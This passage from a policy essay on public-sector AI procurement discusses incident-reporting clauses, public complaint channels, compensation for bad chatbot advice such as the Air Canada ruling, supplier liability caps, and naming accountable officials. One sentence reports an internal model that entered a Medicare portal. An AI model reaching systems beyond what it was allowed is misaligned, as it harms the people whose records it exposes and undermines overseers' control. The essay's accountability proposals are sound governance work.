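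Reporting incidents needs less expertise. A contract could require the supplier to report an incident to a named official within 72 hours, the limit EU data protection law generally sets for reporting personal data breaches to a regulator. The clause would have to cover internal models too, like the one that entered the Medicare portal. Some early reports would be wrong, but that would do little harm compared with leaving a vulnerable system open for weeks, as happened in Australia. Only a law could bind developers that have no contract with the state.

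Members of the public also need a way to report problems. A December 2025 US memorandum requires suppliers of language models to provide a way to report bad answers. Hickok objects that these reports usually go only to the supplier, which decides whether to act on them. The agency should receive them as well, since it chose the product and can stop using it.

Compensation for bad advice is harder to arrange. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for the chatbot. A government could adopt the same rule, so that a claimant who loses money through bad advice could recover it from the department without having to sue an AI developer in California.

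The department could then try to recover the money from the supplier. Software companies often cap their liability at about a year's fees, so under a free licence the cap could be almost nothing. A higher cap would probably raise the price. It may be cheaper for the state to pay claims for small mistakes itself and bargain hard only over liability for large losses, such as a leak of health records.

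Each system also needs a named minister who answers to parliament and a named official with the power to suspend it. Listing both names in the public register would take almost no effort. Neither person could restore a model that the US government had withdrawn, but MPs would know whom to question if the fallback had not been tested.
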